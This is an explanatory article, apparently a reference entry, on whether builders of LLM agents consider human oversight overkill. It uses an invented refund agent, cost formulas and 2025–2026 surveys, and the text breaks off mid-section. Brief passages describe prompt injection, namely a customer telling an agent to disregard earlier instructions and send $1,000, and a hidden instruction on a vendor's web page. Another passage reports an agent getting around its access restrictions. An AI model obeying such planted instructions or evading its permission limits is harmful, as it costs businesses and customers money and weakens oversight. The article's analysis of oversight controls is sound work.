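# Whether developers of AI applications see human oversight as overkill

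## What counts as oversight, and when a check is worth its cost

Human oversight of an AI system means any arrangement that lets a person check, correct or stop what the system does. In software built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, the amount of oversight is largely up to the development team. The team decides whether a person approves payments before they go out, whether anyone reads the conversations afterwards, and how many automatic filters stand between the model and the customer. Some teams think such checks are unnecessary for their product, while others want them but find them too expensive.

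No known survey asks developers outright whether they consider oversight overkill. The available evidence is indirect and covers what developers tell researchers about their controls, what they build, and what they do when a tool asks for their permission. Much of it comes from companies that sell AI tools, which may profit from selling autonomy or from selling the controls. The terms "oversight" and "overkill" also need some care because each covers several things.

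### An agent that can issue refunds

Suppose an online farm-supply shop uses an LLM for customer support. In a simple version, a customer asks how long she has to return a pair of boots, and the model answers from the shop's help pages. This is an LLM application, meaning software that relies on an LLM for part of its work. A wrong answer can start a dispute, but the software only writes text.

Now the shop connects the model to its order database and payment system. The model reads a complaint, looks up the order, decides whether to refund the customer, and calls a function that sends the money. The software has become an agent, meaning an LLM application that takes actions through tools over several steps. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses roughly the same definition, excluding chatbots in which the model does not control the workflow, and gives refund approval as a task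 that suits an agent. The guide also illustrates an attack that security researchers call prompt injection, in which a customer types an instruction to disregard all earlier instructions and send $1,000 to his account.

The shop's developers could add any of the following controls.

| Control | In the refund agent | Does a person act while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval step | The agent prepares a refund and waits until a person allows it | Yes, before the action |
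| After-the-fact review | Staff look over completed refunds and try to reverse the wrong ones | Only after the action |
| Escalation on risk signals | The agent works alone until a signal appears, such as a large sum or repeated failure to understand the customer, and then hands over | Yes, in the flagged cases |
| Guardrail | An automatic filter blocks a suspicious message, or a refund larger than the order | No |
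| Permission limit | The agent's account cannot send more than $500 per refund | No; a person sets the limit beforehand |
| Observability | Logs and traces record each message, lookup and payment | No, unless somebody watches them live |
| Evaluation | The team tests the quality of the agent's work, before release (offline) or on live traffic (online) | Not necessarily; software can do the grading |

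In approval, after-the-fact review and escalation, a person judges particular refunds. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the common patterns for human intervention and treats autonomy as a setting that a team can vary by task and by tool. Guardrails and permission limits carry out a decision that somebody made earlier. Logs and test scores provide information that somebody may or may not act on. A team that removes every approval step but keeps the $500 limit has given up human oversight of single refunds while keeping a good deal of control. That team could honestly answer either yes or no to a survey question about whether it has "oversight".

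Even an approval step can provide no real oversight. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, includes a sample support agent that can cancel orders. A setting on the cancellation function makes the run pause for approval, but a few lines later the sample program approves every pending request itself. It is only a demonstration, and OpenAI notes that either a person or a policy may do the approving. But a team that copied the sample unchanged would have an approval step with no person in it. Automatically approving every request neither checks quality nor preserves authority, which are the purposes that Aalto University's teaching text *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation* gives for review and approval, respectively.

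Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that agent frameworks already provide the pause, and that the hard part is deciding which actions should trigger it. In a common approach described in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), the system first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person. The lists depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. For the shop, this might mean never refunding more than the customer paid, always refunding a lost parcel worth less than $20, and asking a person about any other refund. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a design in which the software coordinating several agents can also call in a person when it detects odd behaviour or mounting costs.

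Guardrails also have gaps. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the shop's front-desk agent passes the customer to a refund agent, a filter on the opening message won't check the payment. The documentation recommends placing the check beside the tool that moves the money. A strict filter there can cause a false block, where it stops a legitimate request by mistake and an honest customer has to wait for her money.

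Products tend to combine these controls. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit the agent's scope, 15 included approval during the run, and 14 let users write rules for the agent. The named examples, such as Claude Code, Cursor and Devin, are largely coding tools, and the counts don't measure how many users leave these features on. Wang and colleagues rate approval as strong protection that demands the most attention from users. They worry about approval fatigue, in which people become less attentive when a system asks them to approve many requests, most of them harmless.

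### Builders and overseers

Research on developers and oversight mixes two groups. The shop's developers are builders, who decide what checks go into a product that support staff will operate and customers will depend on. A programmer who runs a coding agent on her own project is an overseer. She answers permission prompts, a form of approval step in which the agent asks whether it may run a command or edit a file.

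Overseers are the much easier group to study, but even they can be hard to recruit. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work at least weekly. Twelve of them worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer, partly because confidentiality agreements made people elsewhere reluctant to talk. Besides clicking "approve", the developers oversaw agents by restricting them before they started, planning the work with them, watching them run and reviewing the results. They settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for instance by taking passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

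In a survey of coding-agent users, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 147 of 201 developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, but this awareness was not associated with more careful approval. The 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than the others did, for six of seven types of action.

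If technically skilled users who worry about leaked passwords still approve actions without close review, the shop should not assume that support staff will read every refund request. The users' behavior is much weaker evidence of what builders themselves choose. A programmer reviewing file edits loses her own time to each interruption, and version control will often let her undo the damage. In a builder's application, support staff handle the interruptions, while the shop and its customers bear the damage. That could lead a builder to add more approval steps, because someone else has to click through them, or fewer, because someone else bears the loss. So a programmer who approves file edits without close review may still require human approval for refunds.

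This difference in roles also appears in policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes agent developers responsible for building ways for an agent to pause and ask for human input, and makes deployers responsible for choosing which kinds of oversight to use. A company that builds its own agent has both responsibilities.

### Four meanings of "overkill"

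A developer who calls the refund approval step overkill could mean any of four things:

- The risk is small. Harmful refunds are rare, or the sums are trivial.
- The check costs too much. Staff time is expensive and customers dislike waiting.
- The check does not work. Staff approve everything, so the harmful refunds go through anyway.
- Something else already does the job. The payment system caps each refund, say, so a human check adds little.

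These claims need different evidence. Loss records help assess the claim about risk, but they don't show whether staff pay attention. Finding that reviewers miss most harmful actions counts against the current approval step, but it doesn't suggest that the refunds are safe. The claim that another control is enough is the easiest to make too quickly. The developers who trusted passing tests were relying on such a control, and tests can only be trusted for the kinds of faults they check for.

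### When a check pays

A simple inequality brings the four claims together. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, d the share of harmful actions that the check catches, L the loss from one harmful action, and r the cost of one review, including the cost of delay. The check pays when

p × d × L > r.

The left side is the average loss that one review prevents. A small risk means a small p or L, an expensive check means a large r, and a check that fails means a small d. If another control already reduces the risk enough, p or L is small.

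As an invented example, suppose the farm-supply shop also sells tractors, one refund in 10,000 is harmful, and each harmful refund loses $20,000. A review costs $0.50. If reviewers catch 80% of harmful refunds, each review prevents 0.0001 × 0.8 × $20,000 = $1.60 of expected loss, so the check is worth its cost. If they catch 20%, it prevents only $0.40 and is not. The break-even catch rate is 25%. Now suppose the shop caps refunds at $500, which lowers L to $500. Even a reviewer who caught every harmful refund would then prevent only $0.05 of expected loss per review, less than the review costs. With that cap, a developer who called the approval step overkill would be right.

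Comparisons like this are much older than LLMs. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand weighed the burden of a precaution against how likely and how serious the loss was. In 1986 W. E. Deming, a critic of sampling inspection in factories, proposed a cost ratio at which a manufacturer should switch from inspecting nothing to inspecting everything (Baudin, 2017).

The inequality leaves out the reviewer's other mistake, refusing a good refund. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) include it in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. They send a case to a person only when the expected loss from acting automatically exceeds the review cost plus the expected cost of the reviewer's errors. They also prove that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases under review. So as models improve, a reviewer of fixed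 skill adds less accuracy and eventually lowers it. But if a missed fraud costs far more than a wrongful refusal, a cautious reviewer may still be worth paying, even if they are less accurate than the model.

### Reviewing only the risky cases

Real refunds vary in risk, unlike the ones considered so far, and a shop can check only some of them.

With the same invented figures of $20,000 and one in 10,000, an agent that issues 1,000 refunds a day causes an expected $2,000 of harm a day. Suppose the riskiest 50 refunds account for 90% of that, or $1,800. Reviewing those 50 costs $25 and, at a catch rate of 80%, prevents about $1,440 of harm. Reviewing the other 950 would cost $475 and prevent another $160. Reviewing every refund is still better than reviewing none, since it costs $500 and prevents $1,600, but most of the money goes to refunds that did not need review. A developer could reasonably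 call the approval step indispensable for the riskiest 50 refunds and overkill for the rest. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that a team with a limited number of reviews should use them on the cases with the largest expected savings, and that each further review then saves no more than the one before. Reviewers' attention is also limited. As *Minimal Oversight* (2026) points out, time that a code reviewer spends on a reliable module is time lost to the fragile one.

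Selective review may also improve the catch rate. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional request until reaching 20%. On 125 deliberately difficult agent actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer saw every action, and 42% got through when the reviewer saw only 64% of the actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real people, so the percentages mean little by themselves, and measuring catch rates requires experiments with human reviewers. But the simulation shows why a developer who keeps adding prompts cannot treat d as a constant.

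All this depends on the shop knowing which 50 refunds are risky, and a better ranking does not guarantee a better result. Yu and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. Their learned risk score ranked the model's errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did, but it led to higher costs, 0.567 against 0.416 units a day, where one unit is the price of one expert review. The cost ratios were illustrative, and predicting river temperatures differs from reviewing refunds. Still, it may be sensible to start with a simple rule, such as flagging anything above a hundred dollars, which is an example Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* gives for an expense agent.

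Low-risk actions can deserve an occasional look for another reason, which is that agents repeat their mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) imagines a purchasing agent that reads a vendor's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival's prices. The agent then overpays by 20%, forty times, before the monthly review. To capture this, the book writes the expected cost per action as

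T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa),

where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of a review, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the strength with which errors spread. If β is zero, the answer is all or nothing, as with the inequality above. If errors spread, some review can pay even when h is less than c. With h at 0.3 of c and β at 1.5, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed and checks the other 22%, where the simple inequality would have the shop check none. For refunds capped at $500, with h at $0.05 and c at $0.50, β would have to exceed 4.5 before any review paid. The model flatters review somewhat, since it assumes that reviewers catch every error.

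The book also makes an exception for actions that the law reserves for a person, regardless of the calculation. For other actions, the decision depends on the book's equation, but the book acknowledges that nobody has estimated the equation's parameters. It proposes first measuring, in a real deployment, how much harm an unreviewed action does and how far errors spread. Until a team has done that for its own agent, its view that a check is overkill or essential rests partly on a guess about h.

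## What surveys of builders say about the controls in place

Without such measurements of harm, the next best evidence is which controls builders report using. The most detailed account is *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), for which Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Between late July and late October, they also collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Their main results concern the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so some percentages are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

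The researchers came from three American universities, IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Google, Amazon, SAP and other companies funded the work through gifts. The researchers recruited respondents at agent conferences, in a Berkeley online course and through their own professional networks. They expect their sample to over-represent people they know, and they don't present the percentages as estimates for all agents.

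### How far an agent runs before it needs its user

Sixty people answered the survey question "how many steps or cycles can execute autonomously until user input is required?" about a deployed agent. Four steps or fewer was the answer for 46.7%, five to ten for 21.7%, and no limit for 6.7%. The remaining quarter reported a limit above ten steps. Even if the 60 were a random sample, the 68% reporting ten steps or fewer would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

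The question was about how many steps an agent runs before requiring user input, so the answers don't show that two thirds of deployed agents stop every few steps for a person's approval. The farm-supply shop's refund agent, which has no approval step, looks up the order, decides on the refund, sends the money and then asks the customer whether she needs anything else. It has run three or four steps before requiring user input, which puts it in the group that appears most tightly controlled, although nobody approved the payment. An agent that reads 50 old orders before it drafts a refund for a manager to approve would appear much less tightly controlled. The input also need not come from a person, since respondents could name other software as the user, and 7.5% of the deployed systems mainly served software.

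A more relevant question in the same survey was what role the system requires of its users. One option was "approver", someone who approves the solutions that the agent generates. Pan and colleagues describe who the users are, but they don't say there what share act as approvers.

The step counts are more useful for comparing systems at different stages. The typical number of steps rises when Pan and colleagues add prototypes and research projects to the deployed agents. They conclude that builders deliberately limit autonomy to make a product reliable. That may well be right, but the survey didn't follow the same systems over time, so the loosely controlled prototypes may never have reached production.

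### Narrow jobs and fixed workflows

Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an AI agent for insurance looks up a patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks, always in that order. The model has some freedom within each task but can't choose a different goal. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where automatic tests check the work before it leaves.

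Teams also limited what the agent could do. Six let it read data but not change anything. In one case, an agent investigates a failure in a company's computer systems and writes a report, and human engineers decide what to do.

Some teams also reduced risk by releasing the agent to colleagues first, because a mistake inside the company does less damage and someone who can correct it is usually nearby. In the survey, 52% of deployed systems mainly served employees. However, 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had systems serving outside business customers. For systems used by outsiders, teams reported tighter workflows, including mandatory human approval at critical steps.

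All of these choices make harmful actions less likely or less damaging, so a reviewer has less to prevent. A developer with a read-only agent could fairly call approval of each step overkill, since nothing changes until an engineer acts. That design still includes human approval, but at the end of the process, when the engineer decides whether to follow the agent's recommendations. The agent would be much more dangerous if someone later allowed it to carry them out itself.

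Permission limits can also fail. One team tried to give its agent exactly the same access rights as the person using it, but found this hard to enforce because the agent could get around the restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

### Judging quality and approving actions

Pan and colleagues report that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. The figure comes from 31 respondents, 23 of whom selected at least one human method when asked to tick every method that gave them confidence in the consistent quality of the system's outputs. The human options were expert review, manual citation checks, ratings from a crowd of reviewers, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

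The 74% would include both a company that hired testers for a week before launch and a hospital supplier whose doctors check every answer. Respondents could tick as many methods as they liked, so the figure doesn't show that they rely "primarily" on people. Most importantly, it measures how teams judge quality, not whether they use live approval, where a person can stop an action before it happens.

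A shop can have human evaluation of its agent without human approval of each refund, or the reverse. Suppose staff inspect 200 of the agent's refunds at the end of each month and find that 196 were correct. The shop learns from this evaluation how often the agent is right, but by then the four incorrect refunds have been paid. A shop whose manager approves each refund personally may never have measured the agent's accuracy.

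The interviewed teams used people for both evaluation and approval. Medical professionals tested healthcare agents during development, and engineers decided whether to carry out an agent's proposed repairs. Some teams also used an LLM judge, a second model that grades the first one's answers, and all of them combined it with human review. Typically, the judge scored each response, and experts reviewed the doubtful ones plus a random sample of the rest, such as 5%. This resembles reviewing only the 50 riskiest refunds, except that the teams select cases by the judge's confidence rather than the money at stake. If the judge were confident in a wrong answer about an expensive tractor, a human would see it only if it were in the random sample.

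A much larger survey, LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, has the same limitation. It drew 1,340 public responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025. LangChain makes a popular framework for building agents and sells LangSmith, a product for observing and evaluating them, so it benefits if readers conclude that everyone needs such tools. About 63% of respondents worked in technology, and half worked at companies with fewer than 100 people. The report's text summarises the answers about observability and evaluation but doesn't give the wording of the questions.

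Among all respondents, including those still building their first agent, 89% had some form of observability, such as logs or traces. Offline evaluations were run by 52.4% and online ones by 37.3%, while 29.5% did no evaluation. Among the 57.3% who had agents in production, 94% had observability and 44.8% ran online evaluations, but 22.8%, or about 175 respondents, had no systematic test of whether their agents worked well.

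If 94% of production teams have observability and 22.8% have no evaluation, then at least 17% record what their agent does but don't evaluate it. Somebody may still read the logs after a customer complains. The records may be less detailed than the 94% suggests, since only 71.5% of production teams could trace an agent's individual steps and tool calls. Without such tracing, a team might have a transcript of the conversation but no record of why the agent called a payment function.

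LangChain presents its other much-quoted figure, 59.8% for human review, as a share of the organisations that run evaluations, which make up 70.5% of respondents. On that reading, about 42% of all respondents use human review. The term also refers here to people grading outputs, so the figure would include a shop that sends refunds automatically and has staff grade a few each week, but not one that requires a manager's approval for every refund and runs no tests.

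An earlier study at Microsoft, *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), gives a rough baseline from interviews with 26 people working on LLM products there and 182 survey responses about such products. Fewer than 3% of the people emailed about the survey responded. Product teams had already broadly adopted extensive guardrails, but only some had automated their testing from end to end. Over three quarters of respondents reported laborious manual testing as a problem. The study covers one very careful company and its questions differ from LangChain's, so comparing the two sets of percentages would not reveal a trend.

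Half of the people Nahar and colleagues interviewed raised compliance, Microsoft's internal process for meeting legal and policy requirements, as a challenge, and 30.7% of survey respondents reported it too. The paper describes the procedures as lengthy, manual and bureaucratic, which is close to a complaint about overkill. But developers can resent the work a check requires and still want to keep it. One interviewee who called compliance a huge challenge added that the company's care with customer data was obviously good.

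### Plans to add approval

Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) is the one builder survey here that asked specifically about approval features, though only about plans to add them. Cleanlab sold software for catching unreliable AI answers, so it too had an interest in the result. In August 2025 it surveyed 1,837 engineering and AI leaders and kept the 95 with agents in live use. Among regulated enterprises, such as those in finance and healthcare, 42% planned to add oversight features like approvals and review controls, compared with 16% of unregulated enterprises.

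A gap of 26 points looks large, but 95 is a small number to divide in two, and Cleanlab doesn't report how many firms fell on each side. If the sample were split evenly, the two shares would represent roughly 20 firms and 8 firms. The usual formula for the 95% margin on a difference between two shares then gives

1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 47.5 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 47.5) ≈ 0.17,

so the gap would be 26 points, give or take about 17. The true difference could be as small as 9 points or as large as 43. An uneven split makes matters worse. With 20 regulated firms and 75 unregulated ones, the margin grows to about 23 points, and the difference nearly disappears at the lower end. The formula also assumes a random sample, which Cleanlab did not have. Regulated firms probably are more inclined to add approvals, but nobody should build much on the size of the gap.

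A bigger difficulty is that firms can answer "no" for different reasons. A bank that installed approval steps two years ago and a start-up that considers them a waste of time would both report no plan to introduce them. If regulated firms are more likely to have such features already, the 42% could understate how much more oversight they have than unregulated firms. It is equally possible that the figure reflects regulated firms catching up on controls they had neglected. The finding that 84% of unregulated firms reported no plan therefore doesn't show that all of them think approval is overkill.

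Cleanlab's other results make that reading even less likely. Fewer than one in three teams were satisfied with their observability and guardrails, and over 60% planned to improve observability within a year. People who want better monitoring tools don't usually consider them excessive. However, teams could be dissatisfied because their guardrails block too many legitimate requests, and the published results don't separate that complaint from the complaint that guardrails let too much through.

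### Developers as users of agents

Two surveys from 2026 are more recent, but they concern mainly people who use agents for their own work. For Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), the programmers' question-and-answer site surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April and published the results on 27 May. The question was "do you currently allow AI agents to complete tasks without your intervention?" Stack Overflow offered five answers, each with a short description:

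| Answer | Share | What the respondent does |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 36% | Reviews all output before the agent changes anything or opens a file |
| Rarely | 24% | Reviews most of the work and stops the agent frequently |
| Sometimes | 19% | Leaves simple tasks to the agent but often halts complex ones |
| Often | 15% | Leaves simple and complex tasks to the agent, watches closely and stops it occasionally |
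| Mostly | 6% | Lets the agent work for long periods without intervening |

The accompanying article puts "rarely or never" at 63%, although the two answers add up to 60%. It also states that 60% of respondents block agents from making unapproved system changes. The article includes no separate question about blocking, so this may be the same 60% described differently. If so, these respondents reported reviewing the work, which is a weaker safeguard than a technical block. Stack Overflow doesn't say how many people these percentages are based on, and only 59% of the full sample used agents at work.

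*Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) adds that the respondents came from 177 countries and concludes that businesses are reluctant to let agents act independently. That conclusion stretches the result, because the question asked individuals about their own workflows, which is poor evidence of what they or their employers build for others. The answers are also self-reported, and the 201 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* showed how readily people approve actions without close review. Even so, only 6% described long stretches of unsupervised work, which is hard to reconcile with a general belief among developers that checking agents is pointless.

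In Temporal's *State of Development 2026* (2026), 85.5% of respondents trusted or somewhat trusted the agents' outputs, which at first seems to show the opposite. Temporal, which sells software that keeps long-running programs working after a failure, paid the survey company Qualtrics to find 650 people in engineering and technical management who already used agents, and kept 554 responses after removing low-quality ones. Two thirds of the respondents were in the United States and most of the rest in the United Kingdom. Qualtrics collected the answers between 29 April and 25 May 2026, and Temporal published them in August. Writing code was the most common use, so these respondents, too, mostly oversee their own agents.

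In nearly the same weeks as Temporal's survey, 82% of Stack Overflow's respondents agreed that they were concerned about the accuracy of the information agents provide. This need not contradict Temporal's result. Temporal surveyed only people who had already adopted agents, four fifths of them daily users, and it combined "trust" with "somewhat trust", which can include people who are still concerned enough to check an agent's work.

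In Temporal's survey, 41.1% of respondents ran into problems with agents at least once a day. If everybody answered both questions, at least 27% reported both trusting the outputs at least somewhat and running into problems daily. These engineers may review the outputs carefully, or the problems may be easy to fix, so we can infer little from their trust about whether they would let an agent send money unattended.

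Respondents' main obstacles to using agents more were tracking the state of an agent's work, debugging, and managing costs. Temporal's product addresses the first two. Review and approval were not among the top three, which could mean that they cause little trouble or that respondents rarely use them.

### Missing controls and missing reasons

The surveys sound alike when somebody quotes only their headlines, but they count quite different things.

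| Survey | Who answered | What the figures count | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, on steps | 60 builders of deployed agents | Steps until the user must provide input | Whether that input is an approval |
| Pan and colleagues, on evaluation | 31 builders of deployed agents | Human methods for judging quality | Whether anyone can stop an action |
| LangChain | 1,340 professionals, 57% with agents in production | Logs, tests and human grading | Whether anyone can stop an action |
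| Cleanlab | 95 leaders with live agents | Plans to add approvals and review | Whether the firm already has them |
| Stack Overflow | 1,100 developers and other professionals | How often people let agents finish tasks alone | What they build for others |
| Temporal | 554 users of agents | Trust, problems and obstacles | Which controls are in place |
| Nahar and colleagues | 182 Microsoft employees, plus 26 interviews | Problems and practices in quality assurance | Practice at other companies |

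None of these figures measures the share of agents that need a person's permission before a consequential action such as a refund, which would be the most useful number to have. The best substitutes are the interviews by Pan and colleagues, in which some systems include approval at critical steps, and Cleanlab's figures on plans.

The published results are even less helpful on why a control is absent. Pan and colleagues asked what determines how many steps an agent may run, and the possible answers were the complexity of the problem, unpredictability in the agent's planning, preset limits, and not knowing. None of these suited a developer who had removed an approval step because the sums were trivial, or because staff approved everything anyway. The respondents' priorities don't explain missing controls either. When 29 builders ranked five areas of concern, 38% put technical performance first,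 and only 3%, or one person, put transparency and governance first. The researchers point out that a low rank means something else was more pressing, not that governance was unimportant.

AI Engineer (2026) surveyed the permissions that agents hold and presented the results at its World's Fair conference. According to its summary, agents gain write access (the power to change things) before their controls have settled. If that is accurate, some controls are missing because the team hasn't got round to them, rather than because anyone judged them unnecessary.

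The survey that comes closest to asking why teams keep these controls is *On to the Next Bottleneck* (2026), by the venture capital firm Madrona. It asked product and engineering leaders what was blocking their teams from giving AI more autonomy in software development. The most common answer, at around 35% among both small and large teams, was the capacity for validation and human review. In a separate question, 57% reported that bottlenecks had shifted to the queue of code waiting for review. These leaders apparently want to hand more work to AI but still consider review a condition for doing so, and they lack the people to do it.

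## What company leaders say they let AI do without approval

The leaders Madrona surveyed run the teams that do the reviewing, but many other surveys go to executives, heads of IT and business managers, who decide what AI may do in their companies but seldom see the code that enforces those decisions. Their answers describe the policy, or what they believe it to be. The IT services company UST (2026) notes in its own survey that such data reflect "what senior leaders believe and intend".

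Company policy still affects developers. They have to keep any approval step the rules require, even if they find it pointless, and they may not get the staff to run one they want.

### Automated tests in place of a reviewer

The technology news site VentureBeat asks its readers and panel members whether their company would let an agent release a code or system change into the live product because it passed automated tests, with no person checking it first. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose companies had autonomous agents already allowed this for some changes or were working towards it within a year. That figure fell to 56% in August, according to Plumb (2026) in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

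The fall of 19 points may not reflect a change of mind, because VentureBeat didn't survey the same people both times. The August wave had 140 respondents, about 118 of them from companies with autonomous agents. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the July wave, puts that sample at 108. Both groups were self-selected. Even for random samples with the same proportion of companies using agents, the fall would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

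The mix of respondents also changed, with people who have the final say on AI purchases rising from 44% of the sample in July to 53% in August. Plumb points out that the decline also appears among these buyers alone, from 88% to 61%, and concludes that the change in mix doesn't fully explain it. But the samples may also have differed in industry or company size. Companies don't usually rewrite their release rules within a month, so part of the decline probably reflects who happened to answer.

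The headline figures go from 66% in June, reported in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), to 75% and then 56%. However, the June figure includes companies without autonomous agents. In that wave, 22% ruled the practice out, which leaves about 11% who presumably had no such agents or weren't sure. Excluding that 11% raises the June figure to roughly 74%.

| Wave (2026) | Respondents | Allow it or plan to, among all respondents | Allow it or plan to, among companies with autonomous agents |
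|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | 66% | about 74% |
| July | 108 | – | 75% |
| August | 140 | 47% | 56% |

The June and July results are therefore consistent, and the August drop reflects either a real change or an unusual sample. Much of the decline was in the share of companies building towards allowing unreviewed changes, which by the same calculation fell from about 37% in June to 24% in August. The share already allowing them fell from about 38% to 32%.

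The question also covers releases. In the farm-supply shop, it would include whether a new version of the refund agent may go live without approval once it passes its tests. The shop could allow that and still have a manager approve every refund, or it could require approval for new versions but let the agent issue refunds on its own.

Leaders who let low-risk changes go out without review more likely do so because those changes can't do much damage than because they think tests are as good as a reviewer. In June, only 5% of VentureBeat's respondents fully trusted automated evaluation, and half had released an agent or LLM feature that passed the company's tests and then failed in front of a customer. Asked in August which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 30% chose human review and 21% chose automated evaluation. Leaders who plan to spend more on human review are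 unlikely to consider it overkill in general.

### Acting alone within the rules

A much larger survey seems to show that autonomy is already normal. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that more than half described their AI as able to act alone. The share was 59% for chatbots and virtual agents, 54% for standalone generative tools, and 56% each for predictive analytics, language processing and robotic process automation (software that does repetitive office tasks).

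Gadgets Magazine's *79 percent of APAC firms say AI spending is too incremental* (2026) identifies the sponsor as Avanade, an IT consultancy that helps companies adopt AI. Avanade's chief executive used the results to argue that most organisations are too timid and are improving a business model that AI should be replacing.

The wording explains much of the high figure. To count as acting alone, a system had to complete whole processes with no human approval or "act within defined rules without routine review". The farm-supply shop's agent would qualify if it could refund up to $500 by itself, even if staff had to approve larger refunds. A conventional program that copies invoice totals into a spreadsheet every night would also qualify. The near-identical figures for such different technologies suggest that many respondents were describing ordinary automation. Respondents also described their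 own teams' systems from memory.

The shares are much smaller when surveys ask about critical or core work. In HFS Research (2026), 7% of 505 executives at very large companies chose high autonomy in critical workflows on a five-step scale. The largest group, 31%, had AI automating defined tasks under human oversight. Lichtenberg (2025) reports on a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 leaders, in which 6% of companies fully trusted AI agents to run core business processes by themselves. Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services paid for that survey. An executive whose company lets a chatbot answer delivery questions alone but has people approve every loan could truthfully be counted in Avanade's 59% and in neither of these smaller groups.

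Of Avanade's 3,600 respondents, 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control the use of AI, so they were less satisfied with their controls than the autonomy figures might suggest. The same share said AI projects need faster authorisation, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective control. About 79% of all respondents therefore wanted both.

This is probably the closest that any of the executive surveys comes to a complaint about overkill, but it concerns the approval of AI projects, not of each action an AI takes. A manager who has waited six months for the legal department to authorise a chatbot may want faster project approval without having a view on whether the chatbot should need approval for each refund. The respondents also don't seem to put speed first, since 45% listed strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, against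 26% for deploying AI as fast as possible. EY (2026), which also advises companies on AI, reports from its latest survey of American executives that they willingly accept higher overhead and slower rollouts in order to govern autonomous systems, protect their data and depend less on a single supplier. It is easier to accept these drawbacks in a survey than in a budget, but the answer doesn't suggest that the executives think the controls are pointless.

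### Approval in the wrong place

PwC's *Human oversight* (2026), which presents research by the trade publication CIO.com with PwC's British firm, mainly argues that companies are checking the wrong things, which would make it reasonable to want quicker and better control at once. PwC concludes that companies frequently apply human oversight to routine, low-risk decisions, where it causes friction without benefit, while decisions that require judgement often get limited or inconsistent scrutiny. It also reports that 93% of decision-makers call oversight important or critical, but only 7% have it consistently embedded across the organisation.

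In the earlier invented example of the refund agent, the riskiest 50 of its 1,000 daily refunds accounted for 90% of the expected harm. Suppose staff must approve the other 950, perhaps because small refunds were the first task the shop gave the agent, while the 50 large ones go through on a salesperson's word. The shop then spends about three times as much on review as it saves in prevented harm. A developer would be right to call this approval step overkill, and an auditor would also be right to complain that nobody checks the large refunds, since reviewing those 50 would pay for itself many times over.

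If the shop accepts half of each person's argument, it could end up reviewing nothing or everything. Moving the same reviewers to the 50 large refunds would satisfy both people and cost a fraction of what review costs now.

PwC's argument is stronger than its evidence that companies behave this way. It attaches no percentage to the claim about misplaced oversight and gives no sample size for the research. A few paragraphs later, it also says that people are stepping in selectively "at the moments where judgement matters most", because 45–48% of organisations concentrate human judgement on validating outputs, investigating anomalies and monitoring risk. Perhaps PwC means that some companies place oversight well and others badly, but then it would be more useful to know how many do each. PwC also sells advice on AI governance, so it has a commercial interest in telling companies that they are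 checking the wrong things.

Still, a different survey supports the same conclusion. When leaders named technical barriers to putting agents into production, the most common, at 45%, was a limited ability to set clear rules for when an agent may act alone and when it needs approval. Companies that can't write such rules will probably put some approval steps in the wrong place.

### What "69% verified" can mean

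The 45% figure comes from Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026), whose better-known finding is that people currently verify 69% of decisions made by AI agents. The research company Y2 surveyed 919 senior leaders for Dynatrace in November and December 2025. All of them were involved in developing or introducing agents and worked at companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million.

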